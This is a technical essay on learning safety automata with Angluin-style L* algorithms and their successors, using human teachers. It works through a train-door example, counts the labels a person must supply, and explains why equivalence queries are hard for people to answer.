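# Learning safety automata by questioning people: L*-style algorithms with human teachers

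## What a safety automaton is and how it can be learned by asking questions

A safety automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of events, one at a time, and keeps track of whether something forbidden has happened. Engineers use safety automata to specify what software must never do and to check running systems against that specification. Usually somebody who knows the notation draws the automaton by hand or derives it from a logical formula. In active automata learning, an algorithm called the learner builds the automaton instead, by asking questions of a teacher who can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, published the best-known such algorithm, L*, in 1987. She assumed an ideal teacher who never makes mistakes or gets tired. With a human teacher, it matters a good deal which questions the person can answer, and how many.

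### Traces, states and a train

An alphabet is a finite set of events, and a trace is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of those events. For example, a train controller might have four events (start, stop, open and close) and one rule, that the doors must stay closed while the train moves. *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction* (Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues, 2008) uses a richer version of this example, in which passengers can also press an alarm button and the controller has to react. Without the alarm, a very small machine can express the rule.

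That machine is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and a transition function δ that assigns to every state q and event a exactly one next state δ(q, a). To read a trace, start in the initial state and follow δ event by event. The automaton accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. For the train, the transitions are these:

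| Current state | start | stop | open | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, doors closed (initial) | moving | no change | stopped, doors open | no change |
| Moving | no change | stopped, doors closed | trap | no change |
| Stopped, doors open | trap | no change | no change | stopped, doors closed |
| Trap | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The first three states accept. The trap state rejects, and no event leads out of it. For example, "start, stop, open" is accepted because it ends with the train standing and its doors open, whereas "start, open" and "open, start" both end in the trap. Repeated events are harmless, so a second stop leaves a standing train standing. This is a choice, and someone who regards a stop command to a standing train as a fault has a different automaton in mind.

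The automaton needs all four states, because two states can merge only if every continuation gets the same verdict from both. The event open is safe from either stopped state but unsafe from the moving state, so the moving state must remain separate. The two stopped states can't merge either, because the event start is safe from only one of them. The trap differs from the other three because it already rejects. The number of questions that L* needs depends on the size of the smallest deterministic automaton for the target, as Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019) point out in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*.

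Papers define safety automata slightly differently. Dupont and colleagues use automata in which every state accepts and some transitions are missing; a trace that runs into a missing transition counts as rejected. Drawn this way, the train automaton has three states, and the missing transitions replace the trap state. Other definitions allow several unsafe states. These can all be merged into one trap state, because nothing that happens after the first unsafe state can change the verdict.

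### What a safety automaton can and cannot express

The formal idea of safety comes from the study of concurrent programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a property as a set of infinite executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates P has some finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ violates P for every continuation β. The "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Finkbeiner and colleagues call σᵢ a bad prefix.

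So the traces in which nothing forbidden has happened yet form a prefix-closed set, meaning one that contains every beginning of each of its members. Anything forbidden that happens in a beginning of a trace also happens in the whole trace, so every beginning of a safe trace is safe. Once a minimal finite automaton for such a set rejects a trace, it must reject every extension of that trace. All rejecting states therefore have the same future, and minimality merges them into a single trap state, which has no way out. If the set contains every trace, there is no trap state.

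One answer from a person can therefore label many traces. If a person calls a trace of ten events safe, all of its beginnings are safe too. If the person can also point to the event at which a trace goes wrong, every beginning that stops before that event is safe, and every longer one is unsafe.

"The doors must eventually open" is a different sort of requirement, because no finite trace violates it. However long the doors have stayed shut, the next event may open them. Alpern and Schneider defined a liveness property as one that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "the doors stay closed until the train stops, and the train does stop", the first clause is the safety part and the second is the liveness part. Asking whether a finite trace is still acceptable can recover only the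 safety part.

Asking instead whether the doors have opened so far does not solve this problem. L* can learn a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the traces containing at least one open. But this automaton rejects the empty trace and accepts some of its extensions, so its rejecting state is not a trap. A monitor that treated that state as a violation would raise the alarm before the train had done anything.

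Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the same point for computer security, where "no user is ever denied a resource forever" is not a safety property but "no user waits longer than a fixed time" is. For the train, we can add a clock tick to the alphabet and require the doors to open within three ticks of a stop. The automaton then needs extra states to count the ticks, and longer deadlines need more of them.

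For some requirements, a person cannot label a trace by looking at it alone. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on how its output would have differed had the secret been different, so judging this requires comparing several runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues adapt L* to such requirements by letting the automaton read several traces side by side.

### Two questions and a teacher

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, described the kinds of question a learner may ask about an unknown set, two of which matter here. In a membership query, the learner presents one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. In the train example, "Is start, stop, open acceptable?" and "Is start, open acceptable?" are both membership queries. Dupont and colleagues put the question in two parts, as in "Given that the train has started and stopped, may the controller start it again?"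 This probably makes it easier to answer.

In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole hypothesis and asks whether it is exactly right. If it is not, the teacher must produce a counterexample, a trace that the hypothesis and the intended specification classify differently. Suppose the learner has so far gathered only that opening the doors after a start is bad. Its hypothesis might have three states, "not yet started", "started" and the trap, with open leading from "started" to the trap and everything else permitted. One counterexample is "start, stop, open", which the hypothesis rejects even though a stop makes it safe to open the doors again. Another is "open, start", which the hypothesis accepts even though it sets the train moving with its doors open. Angluin assumes that the choice among counterexamples is arbitrary, so a successful method has to work whichever one the teacher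 returns.

She calls a teacher who answers both kinds of query a minimally adequate teacher. Membership queries let the learner choose what to find out, but no finite number of answers is enough to identify the automaton, since infinitely many automata agree with any finite list of labelled traces. The learner cannot rule out, for example, a special rule for the doors after the thousandth stop. Equivalence queries remove this uncertainty. L* builds a hypothesis from membership queries, submits it in an equivalence query, and uses any counterexample to improve it. With such a teacher, L* identifies the target exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

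The case for putting a person in this role is that people can often judge examples of a concept they would struggle to define. Angluin illustrates her queries with poker, where the unknown set consists of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. Anyone who plays can say that a pair of twos loses to a pair of jacks. Writing a complete definition of "beats", with every ranking and tie-break, is much harder, and many competent players would get it wrong. Dupont and colleagues describe the same gap among the future users of a software system. Concrete scenarios are easily accessible to these users, but general goals can seem too abstract, and drawing a state machine by hand is hard. Each scenario covers very little, so the learner has to generalise from them.

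Even membership queries can be hard for a person to answer, because a program can combine events into a sequence that makes no sense to the reader. In the full train example, Dupont and colleagues found that one version of their method could ask about a trace in which the alarm signal reaches the controller although nobody has pressed the button. It is unclear how a passenger or an engineer should answer that. Equivalence queries are a much bigger problem. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer them correctly, and Dupont and colleagues call a user who could do so unrealistic.

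### Running the finished automaton

The main benefit of answering the questions is that the resulting automaton can be reused for other tasks. It can monitor any agent or program that emits the same events. The monitor stores only the current state and looks up the transition before each event takes effect. If the transition leads to the trap, the monitor either blocks the event and leaves the state unchanged, or lets the event through and raises a flag. Otherwise, it allows the event and updates the state. This procedure doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so the railway can replace its driving software with a new program that saves energy, or put the train on another line, and keep using the door rule without collecting new labels.

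Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties if they work by observing a running program's steps and terminating it when it is about to break a rule. One of his examples is a two-state automaton that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. He also showed that several such monitors running in tandem enforce all of their rules. This seems useful when the rules come from people, because one person can answer questions about doors and another about speed limits, and neither has to think about how the rules combine.

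Only safety properties can be enforced this way, but not all of them can. When the doors must open by a deadline, the event that completes the violation is a clock tick, which no monitor can block. Blocking the final step also fails when momentum makes it too late to prevent the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The paper proposes a shield, a component that either gives a learning agent a list of safe actions or corrects the action it has chosen. To compute the shield, the method combines the safety automaton with a coarse finite model of the environment and treats the two as a game in which the system must avoid every state from which the environment could later force a violation. The train doesn't need this planning, because both fatal steps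 are commands that the controller can refuse. For the car, somebody has to supply the model of the environment, because labels on traces do not contain it.

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, list the need for such a model, or for known dynamics, as a typical drawback of shielding. They use the automaton during training instead. For each automaton state, they collect the conditions on transitions into states from which no accepting state is reachable, and negate them. The robot is given the result as a constraint to satisfy while the automaton is in that state. Their automaton comes from a handwritten logical formula, but one learned from a person's answers also has transitions into its trap state, so the construction should work for it too.

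All of these uses assume that something reliably translates raw observations into events. Alshiekh and colleagues make the translation explicit as an observer function, which maps each state of the environment to a label that the automaton can read. On the train, sensors do this. If a bag jams the door and the sensor reports close anyway, the automaton moves to "stopped, doors closed", the controller issues start, and the monitor allows it with the doors half open. The teacher answered every question correctly, and more questions would not have helped. The alphabet can also lack necessary detail. If open does not record which side of the train the doors are on, no automaton over these four events can forbid opening them on the side away from the platform.

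### Permitting the unsafe and forbidding the safe

Even with perfect sensors, a learned automaton can accept a trace that the person would call unsafe, or reject one that the person would call safe. The three-state hypothesis above does both. It accepts "open, start", so a monitor built from it would let the train leave with its doors open. It also rejects "start, stop, open", and because it has no transition back to "not yet started", the monitor would keep the doors closed at every stop after the train first starts.

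Needless prohibitions don't make a system less safe, but they can make it useless. Schneider's analysis shows that a stricter rule always enforces the original one, so the strictest rule, which permits no execution at all, enforces every other rule. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a shield to ensure safety while interfering as little as possible.

The two kinds of error also have different effects over time. After a wrong rejection, the hypothesis stays in its trap state and rejects every longer trace with the same beginning, including the harmless ones. If it wrongly accepts a trace, it may still reject a longer one, but too late to prevent the danger. The three-state hypothesis rejects "open, start, open", but only after the train has moved with its doors open. Most of the mathematics of learning ignores this difference. It treats both kinds of counterexample alike, and Angluin's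 distance for approximate learning is the total probability of all traces on which the hypothesis and target disagree. An error rate of one trace in a hundred could therefore mean a nuisance to passengers or a danger to them.

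## The L* algorithm step by step and how many traces a person must label

L* has to infer how many states the automaton has and how events connect them, using only verdicts on traces and an occasional counterexample. It cannot observe the states directly, so it needs a test for whether two traces lead to the same state.

### When two traces lead to the same state

Let L be the set of acceptable traces. Two traces u and v are equivalent, written u ≡ v, if for every continuation w, L contains both uw and vw or neither. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton for L exists exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each class.

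In the train example, the empty trace and "start, stop" are equivalent, because in both cases the train is standing with its doors closed and the same things may happen next. Every other trace also corresponds to one of the door rule's four states, so there are four classes.

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes L* as constructing this relation bit by bit. The relation's definition covers every continuation, and there are infinitely many, so no finite number of labels can prove that two traces are equivalent, though two labels can prove that they are not. Leucker explains in *Learning meets Verification* that most learning algorithms therefore assume traces are equivalent until some continuation separates them. So as long as the labels are correct, an L* hypothesis never has too many states, but it can have too few, and a counterexample is evidence that it does.

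### The observation table

L* records verdicts in an observation table. Rows stand for traces that lead to states, and columns stand for continuations that might distinguish those states. The entry in row u and column v is the verdict on the trace uv. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata*, an online tutorial, compares a row to a fingerprint. Traces with different fingerprints certainly lead to different states, and the learner provisionally assumes that traces with the same fingerprint lead to the same state.

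The upper part of the table contains a prefix-closed set U of traces, which are the candidates for states. The lower part contains every trace that extends a member of U by one event and is not already in U. The learner needs these rows to find out where each event leads. The set V of continuations starts with only the empty continuation, so the first column records whether the row's own trace is safe.

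Before it can propose a hypothesis, the learner checks two things:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part equals some row in the upper part. If it is not closed, some event leads to a state that the learner has not yet listed, and the learner moves that row to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if, whenever two traces u and u′ in the upper part have equal rows, the rows of ua and u′a are also equal for every event a. If it is not consistent, u and u′ looked alike only because the table lacked the right column. There is then an event a and a continuation v for which uav and u′av get different verdicts, and the learner adds av as a new column.

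Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner can build the hypothesis from it. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, and the row of the empty trace becomes the initial state. The event a leads from the row of u to the row of ua. A state accepts if its row has "safe" in the first column. Closure ensures that every transition leads to an existing state, and consistency ensures that it leads to only one.

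### Learning the train doors

For the door rule, suppose a person labels individual traces and someone or something supplies a counterexample whenever the hypothesis is wrong. In the tables, + means safe and − means unsafe.

The learner starts with a table that has one column and only the empty trace in its upper part. It asks about the empty trace and about each event on its own.

| Trace | followed by nothing |
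|---|---|
| Upper part: empty trace | + |
| Lower part: start | + |
| stop | + |
| open | + |
| close | + |

All the rows are equal, so the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has one state and accepts every trace. The counterexample is "start, open", which the hypothesis accepts even though it opens the doors on a moving train.

Angluin's version of L* adds the counterexample and all of its beginnings to the upper part of the table, which now contains the empty trace, "start" and "start, open". The learner fills in the missing rows, still with one column. The empty trace and "start" now have the same row because both are safe, but adding open to each gives different results, since "open" is safe and "start, open" is not. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds open as a column.

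| Trace | followed by nothing | followed by open |
|---|---|---|
| Upper part: empty trace | + | + |
| start | + | − |
| start, open | − | − |
| Lower part: stop | + | + |
| open | + | + |
| close | + | + |
| start, start | + | − |
| start, stop | + | + |
| start, close | + | − |
| start, open, then any one event (4 rows) | − | − |

The upper part has three different rows, and every lower row matches one of them, so the second hypothesis has three states. It correctly forbids opening the doors while the train moves and allows it again after a stop. But the row for "open" equals the row for the empty trace, so opening the doors of a standing train does not change the state. The hypothesis therefore allows "open, start", which is the second counterexample.

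The learner adds "open" and "open, start" to the upper part. The rows for "open" and the empty trace are still equal in both columns, but appending start to the empty trace gives a safe trace, while appending it to "open" gives an unsafe one. This is another inconsistency, so the learner adds start as a third column.

| Trace | followed by nothing | followed by open | followed by start |
|---|---|---|---|
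| Upper part: empty trace | + | + | + |
| start | + | − | + |
| start, open | − | − | − |
| open | + | + | − |
| open, start | − | − | − |
| Lower part: stop | + | + | + |
| close | + | + | + |
| start, start | + | − | + |
| start, stop | + | + | + |
| start, close | + | − | + |
| start, open, then any one event (4 rows) | − | − | − |
| open, stop | + | + | − |
| open, open | + | + | − |
| open, close | + | + | + |
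| open, start, then any one event (4 rows) | − | − | − |

The upper part now has four distinct rows, because "start, open" and "open, start" share one. Reading off the transitions gives exactly the four-state automaton for the door rule, with the shared row as the trap. For example, "open, close" has the same row as the empty trace, so closing the doors returns the train to its initial state. The answer to the third equivalence query is yes, so L* stops.

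### Counting the labels

The final table has 21 rows and 3 columns, which makes 63 entries, but ten of them repeat a trace found elsewhere in the table, leaving 53 distinct traces. For instance, the verdict on "start, open" appears in both the first column of its own row and the second column of the row for "start". The two counterexamples were already labeled, so a learner that remembers every answer makes 51 membership queries.

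Nearly half of these questions are unnecessary. The table contains 24 traces that extend "start, open" or "open, start" by one or two events, such as "start, open, close, start". The learner already knows that both two-event traces are unsafe, and in a safety language every extension of an unsafe trace is also unsafe. It can fill in these 24 entries itself, so the person has to answer only 27 questions: five before the first hypothesis, nine more before the second and another thirteen before the third. None of the traces the person labels is longer than three events.

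L* does not have to change for this. Leucker describes placing an assistant between the learner and the teacher. The assistant receives every question and consults the teacher only if it can't deduce the answer. His example uses the opposite deduction, in which a positive answer for a long trace also answers the questions about its beginnings. In hindsight, sixteen answers would be enough to label all 27 of the train's traces. Twelve of the safe traces contain the other eleven as beginnings, and the remaining four traces are unsafe. But L* asks about short traces first, so most of the beginnings already have labels by the time the longer traces come up. A learner that asked about long traces first would save labels when the answer was "safe". After an "unsafe", it would still have to find out where the trace went wrong, unless the person pointed to the event.

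The assistant saves many labels when most events lead to the trap, and far fewer when almost every event is harmless. If a trace one event beyond a known state is unsafe, a single answer fills its whole row, and the trap's successors need no answers. For a specification with ten states, including the trap, and twenty events, a table with five columns has about 1,000 entries. If three quarters of the events are forbidden in each safe state, the assistant reduces the person's work to roughly 360 labels, one for each of the 135 forbidden transitions and five for each of the 45 permitted ones.

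### Upper bounds on the number of questions

The train example is tiny, so we also need to know what happens with more states and events. Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, |Σ| the number of events, and m the length of the longest counterexample.

Each counterexample forces the next hypothesis to have at least one more state. The hypothesis starts with at least one state and can never have more than n, so n equivalence queries are enough, including the final one, which is answered yes. The train example needed only three because the first counterexample revealed two new states.

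Leucker gives a bound of O(|Σ|n²m) membership queries for Angluin's original algorithm, which follows from counting the table's entries. There are at most n columns, because every new column separates two states. The number of rows depends on the counterexamples. Each counterexample can add m traces to the upper part of the table, and each of those adds |Σ| rows to the lower part. With the constants kept, the table has at most (|Σ| + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n entries, or 200 for the train. If the counterexamples were a thousand events long, the limit would be about 60,000 for the same four-state target.

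Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed most of this dependence on m. Their version doesn't copy the whole counterexample into the table. Instead, it searches for the one transition where the hypothesis goes wrong, and adds a single column that exposes the mistake. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)*, state the resulting bound as at most n equivalence queries and

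n(n + n|Σ|) + n log m

membership queries. The first term is again the size of the table, which now has at most n rows in the upper part, n|Σ| below them and n columns. The second term is the cost of the search.

To illustrate the search, suppose the second counterexample for the train had been the longer trace "start, stop, open, start", which the three-state hypothesis accepts and the person calls unsafe. After "start, stop", the hypothesis is back in its initial state, which the empty trace represents, so the learner drops those two events and asks about "open, start". The person still answers "unsafe", so the hypothesis was right about the first two events. Next, the learner drops the first three events, since the hypothesis is again in its initial state after them. The remaining trace, "start", is safe. The verdict changed when the learner also dropped "open", so the hypothesis must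 be wrong about where "open" leads. The continuation "start" reveals this error, so the learner adds it as a column.

This is a binary search, so a counterexample of a thousand events takes about ten questions. The method is still in use, and *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) explains how to handle counterexamples in the same terms.

For the train, n = 4, |Σ| = 4 and m = 2, so the worst-case bound, with logarithms to base 2, is 4 × (4 + 16) + 4 × 1 = 84. With the original two counterexamples, Rivest and Schapire's version uses 41 membership queries and Angluin's uses 51. Rivest and Schapire's version never puts "open, start" in the upper part, because that row is the same as the row for "start, open". But the ten traces it avoids all extend an unsafe trace, so an assistant would have answered them anyway. With the assistant, the person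 answers the same 27 questions in both versions.

The bound grows linearly with the number of events and quadratically with the number of states. In practice, the number of events may be the more awkward of the two, because a realistic system emits many events that have nothing to do with the rule, and the learner does not know which ones they are. Suppose that the train also reports events such as "lights on" and "whistle", none of which affects the doors. The target still has four states, but the counts change as follows for Rivest and Schapire's version with the same counterexamples:

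| Events in the alphabet | Upper bound | Membership queries | Questions left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 41 | 27 |
| 10 | 180 | 113 | 81 |
| 20 | 340 | 233 | 171 |
| 50 | 820 | 593 | 441 |

Each irrelevant event adds nine questions for the person, because the learner has to try it in each of the three safe states and follow it with each of the three continuations in the table. A person who knew the rule could say at once that the whistle doesn't matter, but L* has no type of query for that. Pruning the alphabet before starting therefore seems worthwhile, although leaving out an event that matters makes the correct rule impossible to express.

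Requirements that compare several runs need even more labels. Finkbeiner and colleagues' automata for such requirements read one event from each run at every step, so comparing two train journeys turns four possible events into sixteen possible pairs. With four states and counterexamples of length two, the bound rises from 84 to 276. Finkbeiner and colleagues require their automata to give the same verdict whatever order the runs come in, so an assistant could avoid some of this labelling by copying a person's verdict on one ordering to the others.

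### Asking only the questions that separate states

An observation table is rather wasteful because the learner must fill in each new column for every row, and many of the answers add no information. For example, suppose we know that "start, start" is safe but becomes unsafe when the doors open. Based on the table, it must lead to the moving state, since no other known state behaves this way, but L* still queries "start, start, start".

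Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a tree, often called a discrimination tree. Each inner node contains a continuation and each leaf contains a state. To find where a new trace leads, the learner starts at the root, asks about the trace followed by the continuation at that node, and takes the branch that matches the answer. It repeats this until it reaches a leaf.

For the train, the root contains the empty continuation. An unsafe trace goes to the trap after one question. If the trace is safe, the learner appends *open*, and an "unsafe" answer means that the train is moving. Otherwise, the learner tries *start*, which separates open doors from closed ones. Placing a trace therefore takes one, two or three questions, while the full table always uses three.

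With the binary search for counterexamples, such a learner needs 29 labels for the train, compared with 41 for Rivest and Schapire's table. Most of the saving comes from the root, where one question is enough to identify an unsafe trace, even though nobody has told the learner that the language is prefix-closed. Adding the assistant reduces the number to 25, only two fewer than the table needs with the same assistant.

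Worst-case bounds can overstate how many membership queries this method needs. Chen and colleagues give the bound for Kearns and Vazirani's original algorithm as n²(n|Σ| + m), which is 288 for the train, much higher than 84. But they point out that the bound assumes a tree in which every node has at most one child that branches further, which rarely happens. In their experience with verification problems, the tree needed significantly fewer membership queries than the table, but usually a few more equivalence queries. That is a good trade if a computer answers both, but less attractive with a person, who finds equivalence queries harder.

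TTT, a later tree-based algorithm, replaces long continuations in the tree with shorter ones where it can, so that a long counterexample does not make every later question long. Shorter questions could help a human reader even when the number of questions stays the same.

### L# and adaptive questions

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces the more recent L# algorithm. L# stores all the answers in an observation tree, a branching record of the traces tried so far, instead of using a table or discrimination tree. Two points in the observation tree are apart if some continuation has already produced different results from them. The algorithm keeps a basis of points that are all apart from each other, so each must be a different state of the target. The frontier contains the points one event beyond the basis.

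At each step, L# can do one of the following:

- If an event has not been tried from some point in the basis, the learner tries it.
- If a frontier point could still match two different points in the basis, the learner takes a continuation known to separate those two and tries it from the frontier point. Whatever the answer, it rules out at least one of the two.
- If a frontier point is apart from everything in the basis, it is a new state and joins the basis.
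- If every frontier point has a possible match, the learner can propose a hypothesis.

Every question therefore makes definite progress. L# needs O(|Σ|n² + n log m) output queries and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. Vaandrager and colleagues note that this equals the best known bound, which Rivest and Schapire's algorithm and TTT also achieve, so any advantage over them has to show up in practice. On models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, L# needed between |Σ|n and 4|Σ|n queries, or one to four questions to place each frontier point, which is far below the worst case.

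The largest model in that range, with 66 states and 13 events, would still require too much labelling for a person. Its |Σ|n is 858, so at twenty seconds a question even the lowest figure means nearly five hours of work. Each query also provides more information than a single verdict, because the systems in these experiments return an output after every event. A person would give roughly equivalent information by marking the first event that goes wrong in a trace, but not by only labelling the trace "unsafe".

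The same experiments compared L# with TTT, Rivest and Schapire's version of L*, and ADT, an algorithm from Frohme's *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019). During the learning phase, Rivest and Schapire's version used the most input. The basic L# did no better than TTT and ADT, while a variant with adaptive questions was usually at least competitive with both. But when Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the tests that stood in for equivalence queries, all the algorithms used nearly the same amount of input, probably because most of it went to testing. So a better learner reduces the number of traces a person must label mainly when the counterexamples come from somewhere else, and the choice of learner may hardly matter if the person must label the tests too.

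In an adaptive question, the next event depends on what happened after the previous one. Frohme developed ADT for systems that are slow to reset. Restarting a phone simulator can take much longer than sending it another command, so he prefers one long sequence to several short ones. People may well have a similar preference, since continuing a scenario is easier than imagining a new one.

Safety rules don't suit this technique well. An unsafe event ends the scenario, and a safe one can destroy the information the learner was looking for. Suppose we want to know whether the train is standing with closed doors, moving, or standing with open doors. If we try *start* and it is safe, we have ruled out open doors, but the train is now moving in both remaining cases, so no later event can tell them apart. If we try *open* and it is safe, we have ruled out a moving train, but the doors are open in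 both remaining cases. *Stop* and *close* each merge two of the possibilities as well. No single adaptive sequence can identify all three states, so the person has to start again with a new trace.

### Learners that know about the trap

The algorithms so far work for any regular language. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) adapt L# to systems in which every output after an error is also an error. They do this because in many real systems most inputs are invalid in most states. During the opening handshake of a network protocol, for example, anything except a handshake message leads to an error. An ordinary learner spends much of its effort exploring what comes after such errors.

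Their basic algorithm makes two changes: it sends events one at a time, stopping at the first error, and it leaves error states out of the frontier, so it never queries what follows them. When it builds a hypothesis, it directs all erroneous transitions to one sink state, which is the trap state of a safety automaton. In effect, this moves the assistant's knowledge into the learner, which can also use it to choose questions.

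The worst-case bound is still O(|Σ|n² + n log m) queries and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. But Kruger and colleagues also tested the algorithm on protocol implementations, runtime monitors and components of chip-making machines, counting the input symbols used for both learning and testing. Their basic error-aware algorithm beat ordinary L# on every model it could learn within the million-symbol budget. On the largest chip-machine model, which has 115 states, neither finished, but the basic algorithm had found 73 states when the budget ran out and ordinary L# only 27. A variant that also received a complete and correct specification of which traces cause errors learned the same model with about 8,400 symbols on average, although such a specification is rarely available for real systems. On the protocol models, correct but incomplete specifications that the researchers wrote by hand also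 improved on the basic algorithm's results, while specifications that might contain mistakes usually made little difference.

For the train, the error-aware version needs between 22 and 24 labels with the same two counterexamples, depending on which continuations it happens to try first. It skips the empty trace, since no event has happened that could be an error, and it can sometimes place a trace with one question where the tree uses two. The counts for all four learners are as follows:

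| Learner | Labels without prefix closure | Labels with prefix closure |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin's L* | 51 | 27 |
| Rivest and Schapire's version | 41 | 27 |
| Discrimination tree with binary search | 29 | 25 |
| Error-aware L# | built in | 22 to 24 |

On an example this small, knowing that unsafe traces stay unsafe saves more labels than any refinement of the algorithm. I expect the refinements to matter more as the number of states grows, because a learner that uses a table has to ask about every column, while one that uses a tree, or L#, can often stop early. But all of these learners have to try every event in every safe state. With twenty events and ten states, nine of them safe, a person has to label 180 traces, not counting those needed to tell the states apart.

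Whoever designs a learner for safety properties must also decide which traces the person should label unsafe. Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automaton that detect violations. A tight one accepts every bad prefix, meaning every finite trace after which a violation is certain. A fine one only has to accept at least one bad prefix of each violating execution, so it may detect the violation later. The two can differ on a trace after which every possible next event is forbidden, although nothing forbidden has happened yet. A person might label that trace unsafe because a violation is now unavoidable, or safe because none has happened. Either reading leads to a sensible automaton if applied consistently, but if the person switches between them, the labels describe no single target, and L* has no protection against that. The instructions should therefore specify one reading in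 advance.

In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) let the teacher answer "don't care". Their algorithm looks for the smallest automaton that agrees with all the definite answers. They argue that L# suits this setting better than L* because it can choose its next question more freely, whereas L*'s table commits the learner to particular combinations of rows and columns. Their algorithm solved almost all of a standard set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each, while an earlier one based on L* could handle only about half. These results measure computing time, so they don't show how many questions a person would be spared.

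## Why people cannot answer equivalence queries

The label counts for the train's door rule leave out the work of answering equivalence queries. The person labels 27 traces, but somebody must also supply two counterexamples at the right moments and then confirm that the third hypothesis is exactly right. If the same person does this, the three equivalence queries may well be harder than all the membership queries put together.

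### What the query demands

To answer an equivalence query properly, a person has to read the automaton, compare the traces it accepts with the ones they consider safe, and, if the two differ, find a trace that shows the difference.

Reading the hypothesis is the most mechanical part, but it still takes work. The automaton for the train has 16 transitions, and one with ten states and twenty events has 200. A human author would give the states names such as "moving", but L* identifies each state only by its row of verdicts. The reader therefore has to work out what situation each state stands for before judging whether an event should lead there.

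The comparison is harder because the automaton accepts infinitely many traces. A program that holds two automata can still compare them by running both side by side and keeping track of the pair of states they are in. For example, the second hypothesis for the train had three states and the correct automaton has four, so there are only twelve pairs. The program starts from the two initial states and tries every event from every pair it reaches. After "open", the hypothesis is still in its initial state, while the correct automaton has moved to "stopped, doors open". After "open, start", the hypothesis is in its moving state, which accepts, and the correct automaton is in the trap, so that trace is a counterexample. If the program had checked every reachable pair and found no disagreement, the automata would accept the same traces, because longer traces only lead back to pairs it has already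 checked.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to formulas of temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The program takes two candidate formulas and either constructs a trace that satisfies only one of them or shows that they are equivalent. If they are equivalent, it discards one without asking the user anything.

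A person answering an equivalence query has to compare the hypothesis automaton with an intention that they can apply to one trace at a time. If they had written that intention down as an automaton, a program could compare the two, and nobody would need the learner. In this respect a person resembles software that testers can run but whose code they cannot see. Sindhu and Meinke (2012), in *IDS*, point out that assuming that equivalence queries can be answered contradicts the approach of testing software from the outside.

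The person's intention may also have gaps. They may never have considered whether sending a stop command to a standing train is a fault. By approving the automaton, they settle that question and many others like it, probably without noticing.

*Implementing Minimally Adequate Synthesizer* (Mäkinen and Systä, 2000) describes a tool that puts membership and equivalence queries to software designers, and calls providing counterexamples the most difficult part of using it. If a person answers "no" and gives a counterexample, the learner can easily check it by running the trace through the hypothesis and comparing the verdicts. A "yes" is harder to check, because the person may have gone through every transition or may only have looked for a while and found nothing wrong, and L* stops in either case.

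For safety rules, the most important counterexamples are probably the hardest to think of. The crude hypothesis keeps the doors closed at every stop once the train has first started. Anyone who imagines an ordinary journey will find the counterexample "start, stop, open". To find "open, start", they have to imagine a train leaving with its doors open, and then notice that the automaton allows this. In what Angluin calls a subset query, the person checks whether everything the hypothesis permits is safe. In a superset query, they check whether it permits everything that is safe. An equivalence query requires both checks. Ordinary use will usually expose a mistake in the superset check, but a mistake in the subset check may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

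### Whether designers can do better

Those who doubt that people can answer equivalence queries mostly have untrained users in mind. Angluin was writing about domain experts, who know their subject but may not know the notation, and she suggested replacing the query with a check of the hypothesis on randomly drawn examples. Dupont and colleagues were writing about the future users of a software system. Roy and Huang drop the equivalence query because they don't think non-experts can assess whether a specification captures exactly what they intend. Their users only label traces and, if they can, answer questions in ordinary language about what is missing or out of order.

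Researchers who keep the equivalence query put it to trained designers. Mäkinen and Systä require the designer to accept or reject a statechart, a state-machine diagram in a standard software design notation, and to give a counterexample after rejecting one. Barcsa-Szabó, Várady and colleagues at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics propose a similar arrangement in *Towards Interactive Learning for Model-based Software Engineering*. They argue that an automatic equivalence check cannot guarantee correctness, but that when an engineer answers the query, correctness is limited only by the engineer's design skill.

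The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different people. Someone who draws state machines for a living can read one, and a passenger probably can't. But even the designer has no second automaton to compare with the first. Barcsa-Szabó and colleagues observe that engineers find it difficult to keep every property of a planned system in mind, partly because requirements can have hidden implications and contradictions. They give this as a reason not to build models entirely by hand, but it seems an equally good reason to doubt an engineer's approval of a finished model. Their evidence is a proof-of-concept implementation and a case study, and they leave to future work a thorough evaluation, including how much depends on the engineer's skill.

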